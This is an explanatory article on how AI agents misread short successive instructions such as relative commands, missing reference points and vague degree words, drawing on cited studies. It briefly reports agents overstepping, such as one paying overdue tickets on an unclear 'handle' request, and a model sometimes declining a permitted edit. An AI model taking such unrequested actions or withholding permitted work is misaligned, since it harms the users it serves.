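# Interpretation drift across successive instructions to AI agents, and when agents should ask

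## What interpretation drift is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, such as Claude or GPT, carries out tasks for a person by operating other software, such as editing files, booking flights or sending messages. People often direct agents through a series of short instructions, each of which depends on the earlier ones and on the current state of the work. Interpretation drift is a gap that grows over several instructions between what the user means and the interpretation the agent acts on.

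For example, a user is preparing a presentation with an agent that edits slides. The user types six instructions, and the agent carries out each one before the next arrives.

| Instruction | Readings it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "Set the logo to 200 pixels wide" | The height changes in proportion, or stays as it was |
| "Make it 20% smaller" | 20% off the width, or off the area; starting from 200 pixels, or from the logo's original size |
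| "The same again" | Another 20% off (128 pixels), or another 40 pixels off (120 pixels) |
| "Move it left a bit" | Any distance from a nudge to a few centimetres |
| "Now do that to the title" | Move the title, or shrink it and move it |
| "Undo that" | Put back the title, or both the title and the logo |

The first instruction is an absolute command, which specifies the end state. "Make it 20% smaller" is a relative command. It specifies a change, and the agent has to find the reference point, the state or value to measure the change from. "A bit" is a degree word, which describes the size of a change without giving a number.

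Most of these choices do little harm on their own. Suppose the user meant "the same again" in pixels and the agent took it as a percentage. The logo comes out eight pixels too wide, which nobody would notice on a slide, so the user says nothing. Now suppose the user moves on to the title, which is 800 pixels wide, and both parties take "do that" to include the shrinking. The user thinks of the shrinking as 80 pixels in all and expects a title of 720 pixels. The agent makes two cuts of 20% and produces one of 512. The original misreading has become visible two instructions late, and the user can't tell from the slide where it began.

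Real slides are harder than this example. For *EditPPT*, Kim, Jung and Choo (2026) wrote 183 editing tasks for presentations that people had made. They found titles stored as ordinary text boxes, so even identifying "the title" can require interpretation. For 32 of the tasks, they had to accept more than one result as correct. If a user asks for a new font in "all body text", footnotes may or may not count. Their agent completed between 66.7% and 74.9% of the tasks, depending on which of five models ran it (GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Haiku 4.5). Every task started from a fresh copy of the presentation, so the failures did not come from misreading earlier instructions.

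### Other names and neighbouring failures

"Interpretation drift" is not a standard term. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes models getting "lost in conversation", meaning that they take a wrong turn and do not recover. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a mismatch between how users express themselves and how models interpret them. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "context drift" for a gradual departure from behaviour that fits the user's goal. These labels overlap, and some of them cover failures that need a different remedy.

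Forgetting is one such failure. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", models' tendency to recall information less accurately as the text they are working from gets longer. Agents on long tasks also replace old conversation with a summary, which can omit details. But an agent can drift without forgetting anything; it could quote all six instructions and still have the wrong width. Reminding an agent of a forgotten rule will often help, but repeating "the same again" doesn't clarify whether the user meant pixels or percentages.

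Dongre and colleagues tested reminders on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B. At each turn, they measured how far the model's next-word predictions were from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the standard for goal-consistent behaviour. The distance levelled off, and restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns generally lowered it. This gives some reason to doubt that a gap must keep widening as a conversation continues. But it is weak evidence about interpretation drift, because the models played the customer in the customer-service conversations, and because distance from GPT-4.1 is a poor measure of distance from what a person meant. A model that misread the goal in the same way as GPT-4.1 would score as perfectly aligned.

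Disobedience also differs from interpretation drift, because a disobedient agent understands the instruction correctly and acts against it, as when the user has said to leave the title alone and the agent moves it anyway. She, Liang and Kang (2026) make a similar distinction in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, which excludes malicious behaviour and studies agents that act on a misunderstanding, or on an assumption the user gave them no grounds to make.

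Users also change their minds. If the user says "actually, make it 250", the earlier 200 was correct when the agent set it. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses "intent drift" for cases where a request that the user has replaced still shapes what the agent does. The paper also tested whether long conversations alone cause the problem. When the user stated the task once and then only confirmed it for many turns, the average score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single complete request. Conversations of the same length with revisions scored 0.469. In interpretation drift, by contrast, the user's wishes can stay the same throughout. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because an agent told "bigger" has to judge whether the user is correcting a misreading or has a new idea.

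### What the agent has to go on

Anthropic defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". As She et al. describe the loop, the model receives the user's request, picks a tool and fills in its settings. After receiving the tool's output, the model calls another tool, asks the user something or finishes. At each pass, the model works from its context, which contains its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls.

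The context sometimes includes the current state of the work. Kim and colleagues' slide editor converts each slide into a compact list of its objects, with their text and formatting, and changes them through 37 predefined tools. The presentation software cannot describe pictures such as logos, so another model captions each one once. The editor reads the slide again after each attempt. An agent that skipped this step and relied on the conversation would be wrong about a logo's position as soon as the user moved it by hand.

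The user's intention appears nowhere in the context, so the agent has to infer it. Liu and colleagues write the problem as a formula, in which C is the context, I a possible intention and R the agent's response:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over all possible intentions I

The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a given intention, and the second is the probability it assigns to that intention. Suppose an agent can resize a logo flawlessly but assigns a 70% probability to the reading "another 20%" and a 30% probability to "another 40 pixels". If it acts on each reading as often as those probabilities imply, a user who meant pixels gets the right result three times in ten.

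Liu and colleagues argue that larger models cannot close the gap, because different intentions produce the same words, the missing information is absent from the conversation, and the model falls back on what an average user would mean. This is right when the information is absent, but less convincing when the context holds a clue that a better model could use, such as the user's earlier use of pixels as a unit. The formula also assumes that the rest of the conversation stops mattering once the model knows the intention, and the results of Zhang and colleagues count against this. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.778 when given only the correct final request and 0.549 when also given the conversation that had led to it, so a muddled history seems to hurt how well the model carries out the request as well as how well it infers the intention.

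An instruction is underspecified if, even in context, it has two or more readings that lead to different actions. She and colleagues distinguish this from ambiguity, which belongs to the words themselves. The words "move the title" are clear on a slide with one title but underspecified on a slide with two. Missing details are only part of the problem. *DRIFT-BENCH*, a test of how agents cope with faulty requests, also includes false presuppositions. "Undo that" would contain one if there were nothing left to undo.

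### Grounding, and why people leave things unsaid

People face the same problem with each other and solve it jointly. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use the term grounding for how two speakers try to make sure they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. Alan's question alone was a presentation, which Barbara could consider. To count as a contribution to the conversation, it also needed her acceptance, meaning some evidence that she had understood. A nod or an appropriate next move can provide that evidence.

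An agent's edit is a next move of this kind. If the logo jumps to the wrong corner, the user sees it and objects, but if the logo is only eight pixels too wide, the edit wrongly looks like evidence that the agent understood. The problem is worse when the user cannot see the work. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person guided an AI model through a task, with or without a shared view of the work. The researchers expected more clarification and correction without the shared view, to make up for its absence, but they found less. The model often failed to clarify even when the person asked, and it kept its old assumptions after a correction.

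Clark and Brennan explain why people don't write complete instructions. Speakers try to minimise the total effort that both parties spend, and it often takes less work to say something rough and let the listener query it than to compose a flawless sentence. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes the usual pattern, in which the speaker offers a simple phrase and the listener accepts it by letting the conversation continue. It is sensible to say "the same again" to someone who will ask if unsure.

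Brief instructions fail if the listener never asks for clarification. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs of people chatting with OpenAI models and found that the models sought or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, against 6% for the users. Human assistants in a comparison set also did so in only 2% of turns. However, corrections and restatements made up roughly 23% of users' turns with the models and 7% with the human assistants, although the tasks were not identical. These turns also clustered. In one set of logs, the chance of such a turn rose from 12% to 30% if the turn before had been one. A growing gap between what the user meant and how the model interpreted it would produce that pattern, but so would a hard task.

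Those logs come from older models, but the difficulty was still there in November 2026. *PARLEY* (2026), a set of puzzles that language-model agents must solve together, attributes 17.4% of failures to vague or redundant messages that never establish a shared understanding. In one case, an agent named a pink flip-flop as the missing item, learned that this was wrong, and named it again.

### Guessing, asking and reading back

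An agent that receives "the same again" can act on the most likely reading. It can instead ask a clarification question to get the information it needs to choose between readings, such as "Another 20%, or another 40 pixels?" Or it can give a read-back, which states its own reading so that the user can confirm or correct it before the agent acts, such as "I'll take another 20% off the width, down to 128 pixels." A read-back can range from a passing mention to a formal request for approval.

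Liu and colleagues defend guessing what the user means. Training rewards models for being helpful and tends to penalise evasive answers, and users generally want a provisional answer at once. Guessing is reasonable in a chat, where the user can read the answer and reject it, and nearly as reasonable for slides. The defence is weaker when the action is hard to reverse. In an example from She and colleagues, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays some overdue tickets. Paying was one possible reading, but nothing in the context favoured it over the others, and they think the agent should have listed the pending requests and asked.

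Questions take the user's time, and an agent can only ask about an ambiguity it has detected. Read-back can also expose ambiguities the agent has missed. An agent that never considered pixels would still announce "another 20%", and a user who read the announcement could catch the mistake. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) make the general point that besides stating their goals, users need a way to check how the agent has interpreted them.

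### Simulated users and success rates

Measuring this takes many conversations, and people are slow and expensive, so most experiments use a simulated user. This is a program that plays the user's part, usually a second language model with a goal. Laban and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4o-mini a complete instruction and had it reveal at most one piece per turn.

Researchers then report a success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes. A common test is τ-bench, in which the agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in Simulation* that a task counts as a success if the database ends in exactly the right state and the agent's replies contained the required information. The agent's own report of its work does not determine success. In Anthropic's example, an agent says that it has booked a flight, but the outcome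 depends on whether the reservation exists.

Simulated users are easier to serve than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulators volunteered more information and wrote longer messages. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. Drift starts with short instructions, so experiments with these simulators probably understate it. The choice of simulator also affects the success rate, so a difference of a few points between two agents means little if they were tested with different simulators. When Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and switched the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5,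 the success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%.

Success rates can also mislead, because they usually measure how a conversation ends and not how it got there. Zhou and colleagues found that people judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures to be successful. The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the agent shrinks the title when it should only have moved it, and the user restores the title with "undo that". If the final slide is correct, an automatic check would find nothing wrong, even though the user made no progress with those two instructions.

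## Relative and absolute commands

Each instruction to an agent acts on a state, such as the current width of a logo. Let x be the value the user wants to change, and let ← mean "becomes".

| Kind of command | Operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | x ← a | "Set the width to 200 pixels" (a = 200) |
| Relative, by an amount | x ← x + d | "40 pixels narrower" (d = −40) |
| Relative, by a factor | x ← r × x | "20% smaller" (r = 0.8) |

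The result of an absolute command doesn't depend on the old value. "Set the width to 200 pixels" gives 200 pixels even if the agent has forgotten the earlier conversation or made mistakes on the logo five minutes ago. A relative command builds on whatever is already there, including earlier mistakes.

The table also makes relative commands look more definite than they are, because it shows the change starting from the current value. The change starts from a reference point, b, which could be the current width, the width when the user opened the file, or the width of another logo. The operations are therefore x ← b + d and x ← r × b. People often leave out the reference point because it seems obvious to them.

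### The missing reference point

After two cuts of 20%, the 200-pixel logo in the slide example could be 128 or 120 pixels wide, depending on whether the second cut is 20% of the current width or of the original. Both readings give 160 pixels after the first cut, so a correct first result doesn't show that the user and the agent agree. The gap widens with each further cut, and after the fifth the logo would be about 66 pixels wide on the first reading and zero on the second.

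The same problem arises when people try to reverse a percentage change. If a logo has shrunk from 200 pixels wide to 160 and the user asks for it to be "20% bigger", the agent will make it 192 pixels wide rather than 200, unless it calculates the 20% from the original width.

Laban and colleagues used a maths problem with a missing reference point in their experiments on conversations that reveal a task piece by piece: Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increases its value by 150%. How much profit does he make?

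- If the base is the purchase price, the value rises by 1.5 × $80,000 = $120,000, to $200,000. Josh has spent $130,000, so his profit is $70,000.
- If the base is everything he has spent, the value rises by 1.5 × $130,000 = $195,000, to $325,000, and his profit is $195,000.

The answer key has $70,000, which fits the better reading of the original problem. There, "This increased the value" refers to the repairs, so the starting value should be the value before them. This reading still assumes that the house was worth what Josh paid. In the version split across several turns, the user just mentions that the house value went up by 150%. Without "this" to link the increase to the repairs, someone who has just heard about $50,000 of repairs might reasonably include them in the base. A model that did so would be marked wrong for its choice of base, even if its arithmetic was correct.

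Percentage changes are also ambiguous when the value is itself a percentage. If a picture's opacity is 40% and the user wants it "10% higher", the agent could multiply by 1.1 and get 44%, or add ten percentage points and get 50%. Sometimes the current value resolves the ambiguity. If the opacity is 0%, multiplying does nothing, so the user almost certainly means percentage points. At 40%, both readings produce a visible change, so the agent can't use the current value to tell which one the user means.

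### "Moved forward two days"

A relative command can be ambiguous even when it gives the starting point and the size of the change. For decades, psychologists have told people that "next Wednesday's meeting has been moved forward two days" and asked them to name the new day.

*Can co-speech gestures alone carry the mental time line?* (Winter and Duffy, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which English speakers were asked the new day of a Wednesday meeting that had been "moved forward two days." About 54% answered Friday and 46% Monday. Both groups moved the meeting two days from Wednesday, but they disagreed about the direction, so their answers were four days apart.

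*The Roles of Body and Mind in Abstract Thought* (Boroditsky, Ramscar and Frank, 2001) sets out the usual explanation, which is that English speakers picture time in two ways. If you picture yourself moving through time, "forward" is the direction you are heading, so the meeting moves to Friday. If you picture events coming towards you, "forward" brings the meeting closer, so it moves to Monday. In the study, 333 people at San Francisco airport answered the question. Of those who had just flown in, 76% answered Friday, compared with 62% of those waiting to depart and 51% of those waiting to meet someone.

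Much smaller prompts may also matter. Matlock, Holmes and colleagues (2011), in *Even Abstract Motion Influences the Understanding of Time*, had students fill in a list of numbers before answering. Of those who counted up from 5 to 17, 75% chose Friday, against 39% of those who counted down. Other attempts to push people towards one answer have had mixed results, so the split in answers is much better established than any particular way of shifting it. Fletcher, Houghton and Spence (2024), in *Approaching future rewards or waiting for them to arrive*, gave 599 people in the UK map exercises meant to evoke one picture of time or the other, and only the exercise about people approaching the participant had the intended effect.

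In an online experiment by Winter and Duffy, most American participants moved the meeting earlier whether they heard "backward" or "forward". They watched a video of a speaker announcing the change, and 86% of those who heard "backward" answered Monday, compared with 56% of those who heard "forward".

Interpretation also varies by language, according to a review by Feist and Duffy (2023), *To each their own*. Over 80% of Swedish speakers choose Friday, while up to 95% of Standard German speakers choose Monday. In one Mandarin study, 87% chose Monday when the question used a phrase meaning "forward move", but only 41% did when it used the verb "move" alone. An agent that serves people in several languages therefore can't rely on one translation of "forward", and a German speaker writing in English might mean something different from a Swedish speaker.

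Adding the result is an easy way to avoid the problem. Jan (2026), arranging a meeting on a C++ mailing list, wrote that the proposed dates "have been moved forward by two weeks" and listed the new dates, September 2 to September 11, in the next sentence. Anyone who had misread "forward" would have found out at once.

### How errors add up

Suppose a user gives n relative commands in a row and looks only at the final result. Each time, the agent's change differs a little from the one the user had in mind. Call these errors e₁, e₂ and so on. Each command starts where the last one finished, so the final error is their sum:

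E = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

If the errors are independent and average zero, some of them cancel. Let s be their standard deviation, a measure of their typical size. Each error has variance s², and the variances of independent errors add, so the final error E has variance n × s² and standard deviation s × √n. If the agent instead overshoots by the same amount c every time, nothing cancels and E is n × c.

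The difference is large even over a short conversation. After nine commands, the logo is typically about 15 pixels out of place if s is 5 pixels, and 45 pixels out if c is 5 pixels. Constant errors are probably more realistic for an AI agent, because a model that misreads "left a bit" once is likely to misread it the same way a minute later, with its earlier move in the context to follow.

When commands use percentages, the errors multiply. If an agent makes the logo 2% too wide at each step, the logo will be about 22% too wide after ten steps, since 1.02 to the tenth power is about 1.219.

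An absolute command resets both kinds of error, but only for the value it names. After "set the width to 160 pixels", the only error left in the width is any the agent makes in carrying out that command. If nine nudges have also pushed the logo too far left, setting its width won't correct its position.

### When the user can see each result

People rarely give nine commands with their eyes shut. More often the user looks at each result and asks for whatever correction remains. Let e be the remaining error, and suppose that the agent delivers k times the change the user wants. The new error is then

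e − k × e = (1 − k) × e

The error shrinks only if 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, so k must lie between 0 and 2. Here is what happens to a logo that starts 40 pixels too far to the right. A negative number means it is too far to the left.

| k | Error at the start and after each of three corrections (pixels) |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 40, 60, 90, 135 |
| 0.5 | 40, 20, 10, 5 |
| 1 | 40, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | 40, −20, 10, −5 |
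| 2 | 40, −40, 40, −40 |
| 2.5 | 40, −60, 90, −135 |

This leaves considerable room for error. An agent that delivers half of what the user wants, or one and a half times as much, still gets within 5 pixels after three corrections. That tolerance largely explains why people can manage with commands as vague as "a bit more".

Feedback also stops new errors from accumulating. Suppose each correction adds an independent error of spread s. Once the process settles, the variance V satisfies V = (1 − k)² × V + s², which gives a spread of s ÷ √(k × (2 − k)). This is s for k = 1 and about 1.15 × s for k = 0.5. If each correction also overshoots by a constant c, the average error settles at c ÷ k. Without feedback, both the spread and the average error would keep growing with each command.

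If k is negative, the agent moves in the wrong direction, and asking for more makes things worse. Suppose a user wants to move a Wednesday meeting to Friday and says "forward two days", but the agent reads "forward" as "earlier" and moves it to Monday. The meeting is now four days too early, so the user says "no, four days further forward", and the agent moves it to Thursday of the week before. At this point most people would stop using relative commands and say "Friday".

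All of this depends on the user noticing the error, and users probably won't correct a logo that is eight pixels off. Feedback also comes too late for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email that is too long. Each correction also takes the user another turn, so an agent with k = 0.5 is safe but tiresome to use.

### Repeating a command after a failure

Agents act by calling other software, and these calls sometimes fail. Suppose an agent tells a slide editor to reduce a logo's width by 20% and gets a timeout, meaning no reply came in time. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the editor never made the change or made it and the reply got lost.

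If the agent repeats the call, the logo ends at 160 pixels in the first case and at 128 in the second. If the call had been "set the width to 160 pixels", repeating it would have given 160 in both cases. Programmers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once (f(f(x)) = f(x)). Setting a value is idempotent, but adding to it is not, unless the amount is zero. Eight pixels hardly matter on a slide, but repeating "transfer another $500" can send the money twice.

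The simplest precaution is to check the current state before retrying. If the width is already 160, the first call worked. The agent can also read the width first, calculate that 20% off 200 is 160, and send the absolute command. The user can still speak in relative terms, and a retry can't shrink the logo twice. This does not work for actions such as sending a message, which have no target value to set. For these, software designers often attach a unique number to each request so that the receiving program can recognise and ignore duplicates.

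Users can cause the same problem. If the screen is slow to update, a user may type "20% smaller" again, thinking that nothing happened. The agent then has to decide whether the user is repeating the old request or asking for a second reduction. If the user repeats "set it to 160", the agent doesn't have to decide, because the result is the same either way.

### Naming the place or the direction

Researchers compared the two kinds of command long before AI agents existed, in dictation software that people with spinal cord injuries and others used for writing without a keyboard. To fix a mistake, the user first had to move the cursor to it by voice. A relative command, such as "move up two lines", depends on the cursor's current position, while an absolute command, such as "select" followed by the target word, names the destination.

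Sears, Feng and colleagues (2003), in *Hands-free, speech-based navigation during dictation*, found that naming a direction worked less well than naming the target. The users spent about a third of their time moving around the document. In an earlier report on this research, *Improving Speech Recognition for Communication-oriented Activities*, Sears (2001) found that nearly 18% of all navigation commands failed. In over 99% of the failures, the software changed the text, moved the cursor to the wrong place or did nothing.

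A misplaced cursor causes more trouble for someone using relative commands than for someone using absolute ones. If the cursor is three lines too low, the next "move up two lines" also ends three lines too low, while "select Thursday" works from anywhere, although it is ambiguous if "Thursday" appears twice. Relative commands also require the user to count lines.

These results need care when applied to AI agents, because almost all the failures happened when the software misrecognized the user's words, the user gave a command that did not exist, or the user paused halfway through. Hardly any could have come from the software misinterpreting a valid command it had recognized correctly, which is the problem with "forward two days". So the studies support naming the destination, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with interpretation.

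A named target is not always the most convenient choice either. In *Speech-based navigation and error correction*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2011) compared the usual mixture of target and direction commands with a system based on anchors in the text. The two were equally efficient, but participants found the anchors easier to use and produced better text with them.

Hara and co-authors studied people editing text by voice when they could not easily look at it, such as while walking or cooking. To correct "he go there", a user could give a command, "replace go with goes", or say the corrected sentence, "he goes there". Restating the text worked significantly better for more complex edits, while commands suited the smallest ones. That makes sense, because restating takes more words but spares the user from describing the change. Commands are also riskier to repeat, since a crude search-and-replace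 that runs "replace go with goes" twice produces "he goeses there".

### When a relative command is better

An absolute command needs a value, and the user often doesn't have one. Someone can see that a logo is too big without knowing that it should be 163 pixels wide. With relative commands and a view of the result, they can find the right size by eye and never learn the number. Requiring absolute commands would only move the guessing from the agent to the user. How much an agent should change when told "a bit" is a separate difficulty, which experiments have measured.

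Absolute commands can also be out of date by the time they run. Suppose a shop has ten lamps in stock, and two agents each sell one at about the same time. Both read the stock level as ten and set it to nine. The shop now has eight lamps but a record of nine. If each agent had subtracted one, the record would be right whichever acted first. An absolute command is safe to repeat because it ignores the old value, but for the same reason it overwrites changes that others have made.

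This can also happen with one user and one agent. The user sees a 200-pixel-wide logo, decides that it should be a fifth narrower and types "set it to 160". Meanwhile, a colleague has switched the presentation to a larger slide format, which doubled the size of everything on the slide. The logo is now 400 pixels wide, so a fifth narrower would be 320, but the agent follows the command and sets it to 160. The command "20% smaller" would have produced the intended width.

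Agents can get most of the benefits of both relative and absolute commands by adding a condition to the absolute one, such as "set the width to 160 pixels if it is still 200." If a colleague has changed the logo's width in the meantime, the command fails, and the agent can look again before it overwrites anything. If the command times out and the agent repeats it, the worst outcome is that the second attempt is refused because the width is already 160.

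## How much "a little more" is

When a user asks an agent to move a logo on a slide "left a bit", the agent has to choose a distance in pixels because the slide editor requires one. The language model generates this number as it fills in the settings of the tool call, drawing on its training and context as it does for any other text, rather than looking it up in a table of sizes. The user sees the logo move but isn't told whether the agent chose 10 pixels or 40.

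Some software keeps vague amounts separate from exact ones. Under Google's *Smart Home Brightness Trait Schema*, "Brighten my light by 20%" puts 20 in a percentage field. "Dim my light a little" puts −1 in a different field, which grades the size of the change from 0 to 5 and uses the sign for its direction. Google's *Smart Home TemperatureSetting Trait Schema* makes the same split between "Turn down 5 degrees" and "A lot warmer". The light still needs a rule for how much one grade changes the brightness, but if the manufacturer fixes that rule, "a little" will at least mean the same thing each time.

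### An order without amounts

Degree words rank changes without specifying their size. Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, treat an adjective such as "expensive" as placing things on a scale of ordered degrees, in this case of cost. Something is expensive if its cost exceeds a standard that depends on what the speaker is comparing it with. "Very" raises that standard by some amount, which is large for a space station and small for airport coffee. Similarly, "much wider" means a bigger change than "slightly wider", but neither phrase specifies a number of pixels.

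Psychologists have tried to put numbers on words like "slightly". Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, looked for a "law of word mixture", and the answer in *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959) was that an adverb multiplies the adjective's rating. If people rate "pleasant" at 2 and "slightly" multiplies by 0.5, "slightly pleasant" should come out at 1. Even if this works for ratings, it doesn't tell an agent how far to move for "slightly left", because plain "left" has no agreed distance to multiply.

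People roughly agree on the order of the words, and researchers have measured how they space them. For *Evaluating Qualifiers in Rating Scales*, Earp, Fox and Kaplan (2019) at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asked several hundred people online to rate "how much" each term meant on a slider from 0 to 100. For *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis*, Sönning (2024) averaged the results of three older studies that used a scale from 0 to 10. The table multiplies those averages by ten.

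| Word | Earp and colleagues, median | Standard deviation | Sönning, average × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a little | 15 | 21 | – |
| slightly | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| mildly | 31 | 19 | – |
| somewhat | 42 | 18 | 35 |
| moderately | 51.5 | 14 | – |
| very much | 83 | 16 | 87 |

"Somewhat" is 24 points above "slightly" in one column and 11 in the other, so even the averages are only a rough guide. Individuals differ more. The standard deviation for "slightly" is larger than its median, though careless answers probably account for part of that, since "not at all" can hardly mean anything except zero and still had a standard deviation of 26. Earp and colleagues compared the slider values with answers to real surveys and also found signs that the value people give a word depends on the other options available.

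A slider measures how much of a quality a word expresses, whereas an agent needs an amount in real units. Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, came closer to measuring such amounts. They asked 30 people to guess the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers described as "expensive" with one of 40 adverbs, such as "extremely" or "quite". Longer and rarer adverbs drew higher prices, but length and rarity explained only 1.5% of the variation in log price. Adding the person and the object to the model raised this to 72%. To interpret "very expensive", an agent should therefore find out who is speaking and what they are describing.

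### Ten words and five numbers

In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) measured how Claude Haiku 4.5 turns degree words into numbers. The model managed an imaginary workforce whose time was split between three tasks, with shares that had to add up to 100%. It received instructions that differed only in the degree word, such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation", and set the new share through a tool. Tabach tested each of ten degree words 30 times, starting afresh each time, with the model's randomness setting at zero.

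| Word | Median share chosen for innovation |
|---|---|
| moderately | 45% |
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 60% to 70% |
| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The ten words produced five distinct medians. The four weak words gave exactly 50% in all 120 of their runs, although people on average place "slightly", "mildly" and "somewhat" well apart. "Moderately" came out below "slightly". Tabach suggests the model may have taken "moderately" as a call for restraint, as in "keep things moderate".

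The 50% may be a hedge that commits the model to as little as possible. It could also be the model's standard answer to any request for more, since Tabach didn't test "more time" without a degree word. These instructions also didn't mention the current share, so the model had to choose a new share without knowing what it was increasing from, and half is an understandable guess.

In a further 3,000 runs, the instruction gave the current share, which ranged from 0% to 89%. Tabach then tested separately how much of the variation in the model's output, after ranking, each factor could account for. The starting share scored 0.782 and the word 0.079. (These come from two different tests, so they are not slices of one total.)

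This contrast is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it appears. The tests seem to use the model's final share, which was bound to depend mostly on the starting share because the starting points were so far apart. An agent that always added 5 points for "slightly" and 20 for "drastically" would be consistent and still show the same pattern.

The size of the change is better evidence. From a starting share of 0% or 5%, the stronger words led to a final share about 40 points higher than the weaker ones did. From 50%, the gap was 5 points. From 75%, every word from "slightly" to "drastically" had a median of 80%, even though the share could have risen by 25 points. A user who learned the effect of "significantly" at the start of a task would have misjudged it later.

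At 89%, some words led the model not to act. "Slightly" and the other words up to "moderately" produced a small increase every time. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no tool call in any of their 90 runs, and "dramatically" produced one in 30. The model replied in text instead, usually citing the rule that the shares must add up to 100%. Yet "drastically" led it to act in 28 of 30 runs, with a median of 91.2%. Tabach attributes this to the model taking "drastically" to mean "as much as possible", which it could still do. Declining can be reasonable when there isn't room for a considerable increase, but a user would hardly expect the outcome to depend on whether they wrote "drastically" or "dramatically".

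Tabach repeated everything with more randomness, for 6,620 runs in all. The outputs varied more, but the ten words still produced only six distinct medians. When an instruction gave an exact number, the model reproduced it every time.

The study covers one small model and one artificial task, and every instruction asked for an increase. Tabach chose the order of the ten words without checking it against people's judgments, and plans a survey to do so. The human figures above suggest that the model lost distinctions that people make on average, but they can't show that any particular user would have wanted something other than 50%.

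### The right direction and the wrong distance

Nobody in Tabach's experiment had a particular share in mind, so no answer was wrong. *ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with a definite target. A model guessed a colour from a name such as "southern lime green", and a program that knew the intended colour replied with corrections such as "make it darker and more green". The error is the straight-line distance between the guessed and intended colours in a space with three axes (dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow).

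Across 1,000 names, three rounds of correction cut Qwen3-14B's mean error from 42.33 to 22.15. This is equivalent to removing about a fifth of the remaining error each round, which is slow for a model that is always told the right direction. Only 38 of the final guesses were within 5 units of the target. The corrections contained no degree words, so the model had to choose every distance itself. It also saw only the name, its latest guess and the latest correction, so it couldn't learn from earlier overshoots.

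To study distance alone, Loyola and colleagues gave the model a starting colour and one instruction, such as "make it somewhat more red". The median movement towards red was about 1.1 units for "a little", 6.8 for "somewhat" and 76.3 for "much". The three words are in the right order, but "much" moved the colour about 70 times as far as "a little". On the slider of Earp and colleagues, "very much" is between five and six times "a little". The slider stops at 100, so the comparison is loose, but the model's spacing still looks very strange. The distances also varied with the direction and the model. "Much" lighter moved the colour by about 30 units, and "a little more red" moved it nearly five times as far with Gemma 4 12B as with Qwen.

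Suppose the colour needs to be 24 units redder. With Qwen's typical steps, the three phrases would give these results:

| Phrase | Step towards red | Distance from the target afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| a little | 1.1 | 22.9 |
| somewhat | 6.8 | 17.2 |
| much | 76.3 | 52.3 |

All three obey the instruction, but "much", a natural choice for a large change, leaves the colour more than twice as far from the target as before. As with repeated corrections to a logo, a step in the right direction increases the error if it is more than twice the change needed, or more than 48 units here.

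With three axes the limit can be tighter, because a model that makes a colour redder may also change its lightness. Let v be the distance to the target. A step at an angle θ from the direction of the target reduces the error only if it is shorter than 2v cos θ. At 60 degrees, any step longer than v increases the error.

The smaller the error, the easier it is to overshoot when correcting it. In one game, the guess for "dull toy red" started 2.4 units from its target. The program prompted the model for a correction in a valid direction, and the revision increased the error by 28 to 47 units, depending on the colour format the model had to use. This is only one case, but it's a good reason to stop when the result is close enough.

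### Choosing words by their measured effect

A speaker who knows that a model makes an enormous change when told "much" can say "somewhat" instead. Loyola and colleagues automated this choice. They measured the median step for each phrase and direction on 32 colours, then had a program pick the phrase whose median step was closest to the change needed. They compared this with a fixed rule that chose "a little" for gaps under 9 units, "somewhat" for gaps from 9 to under 18, and "much" for gaps of 18 or more. They tested both methods on 128 new starting colours, with intended changes of 6, 12 or 24 units and one step allowed per change.

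| Instruction | Mean error, Qwen3-14B | Mean error, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 11.91 | 8.36 |
| Degree word from the fixed rule | 12.36 | 11.06 |
| Degree word from measured steps | 6.86 | 5.89 |
| Exact number | 0.35 | 0.08 |

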